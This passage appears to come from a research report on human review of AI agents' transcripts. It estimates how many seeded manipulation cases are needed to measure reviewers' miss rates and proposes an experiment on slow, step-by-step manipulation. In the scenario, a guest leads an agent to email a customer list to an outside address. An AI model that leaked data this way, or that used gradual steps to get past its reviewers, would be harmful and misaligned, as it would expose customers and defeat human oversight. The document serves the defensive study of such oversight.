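In both experiments, a quarter of all trials were seeded. At that rate, a company whose reviewers read 500 long transcripts a week would have to add 167 seeded ones, which would take about 15 more full-time readers. A company that only wants to measure its hit rate can use far fewer seeded transcripts.

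### How many seeded cases are enough

Suppose reviewers catch all 30 seeded cases in a test. If their true miss rate is *m* and the cases are independent, the chance of this is

(1 − *m*)³⁰

For a miss rate of 9.5%, that comes to 5%. So even after a perfect score, the organisation can be 95% confident only that reviewers miss fewer than about one case in ten. Ruling out smaller miss rates takes many more cases:

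| Seeded cases, all caught | Miss rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 30 | Above 9.5% |
| 59 | Above 5% |
| 299 | Above 1% |

Imperfect scores are also imprecise. Reviewers who catch 18 of 30 cases have a measured hit rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 77%.

A team is much easier to measure than one person. A full-time reader gets through about 11 or 12 long transcripts a week. If one in 20 is a seeded case, that reader will take about a year to see 30, while a team reading 500 transcripts a week will see 30 in little more than a week. But the team's average could hide one reviewer who misses nearly everything.

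These calculations apply only to manipulation that resembles the seeded cases, so a test using thirty versions of the same trick mostly measures how well reviewers recognise that trick. The organisation should also check a sample of reviewers' flags on ordinary transcripts to estimate the false-alarm rate.

### An experiment on slow manipulation

No published study seems to have tested whether reviewers catch slow manipulation in agents' transcripts. Among the closest studies, *CogManip* (2026) had people label 300 conversations, but in these an AI was manipulating a simulated user. Neither Li and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues tested gradual persuasion of an agent.

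A direct test would use three versions of each transcript. Suppose all three end with an agent emailing a customer list to an outside address. In the harmless version, the agent's owner has authorised this. In the abrupt version, a guest asks for it in one message. In the slow version, the guest gets the same result through many small requests. All three should be equally long, so the abrupt version would need more ordinary conversation around the request. The researchers would make both short and long sets of the three versions.

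Researchers would randomly assign reviewers to read with or without a written baseline, and with or without software that marks suspicious passages. Each reviewer would see harmless cases, abrupt manipulation and slow manipulation, but never two versions of the same task. The researchers would record the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and what the reviewer wanted to do about each case. Some reviewers should receive the transcript one step at a time, as they would in live approval, so the researchers can record when each reviewer objects.

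The most important comparison is between abrupt and slow cases. If reviewers caught both equally often, small steps would not be the problem critics describe. If reviewers caught slow cases less often than abrupt ones without a baseline, but equally often with one, providing a baseline would be a cheap remedy for organisations. If they still missed most slow cases with a baseline and software, fixed limits would be a better investment than more reviewers.

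The experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 50% and 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 93 independent judgements per group. To detect a difference between 60% and 70%, they need about 356 per group. Testing whether a baseline narrows the gap between abrupt and slow cases takes about four times as many judgements as testing a gap of the same size between two groups. To detect a narrowing of 20 points, researchers need roughly 740 judgements in total, instead of 186.

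Several judgements by one person aren't fully independent, because some people are more suspicious than others. If each reviewer judged 10 manipulated transcripts and the correlation between their judgements was 0.1, the 93 judgements needed per group would rise by a factor of 1.9, to about 177 from 18 reviewers. Researchers would also need many different transcripts, so that one unusually obvious case doesn't decide the result.

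Making manipulation realistically rare would add the most reading time. If only one transcript in ten contained manipulation, reviewers would have to read 930 transcripts to produce 93 judgements of manipulated ones. With 50,000-word transcripts, that is more than 3,200 hours of reading for a single group. Researchers could instead use mostly 5,000-word transcripts in the main test, half of them manipulated, and run a smaller test with long transcripts and rare manipulation. The main test would probably overstate how often reviewers would catch manipulation at work, but it could still show whether slow manipulation is harder to catch than abrupt manipulation.
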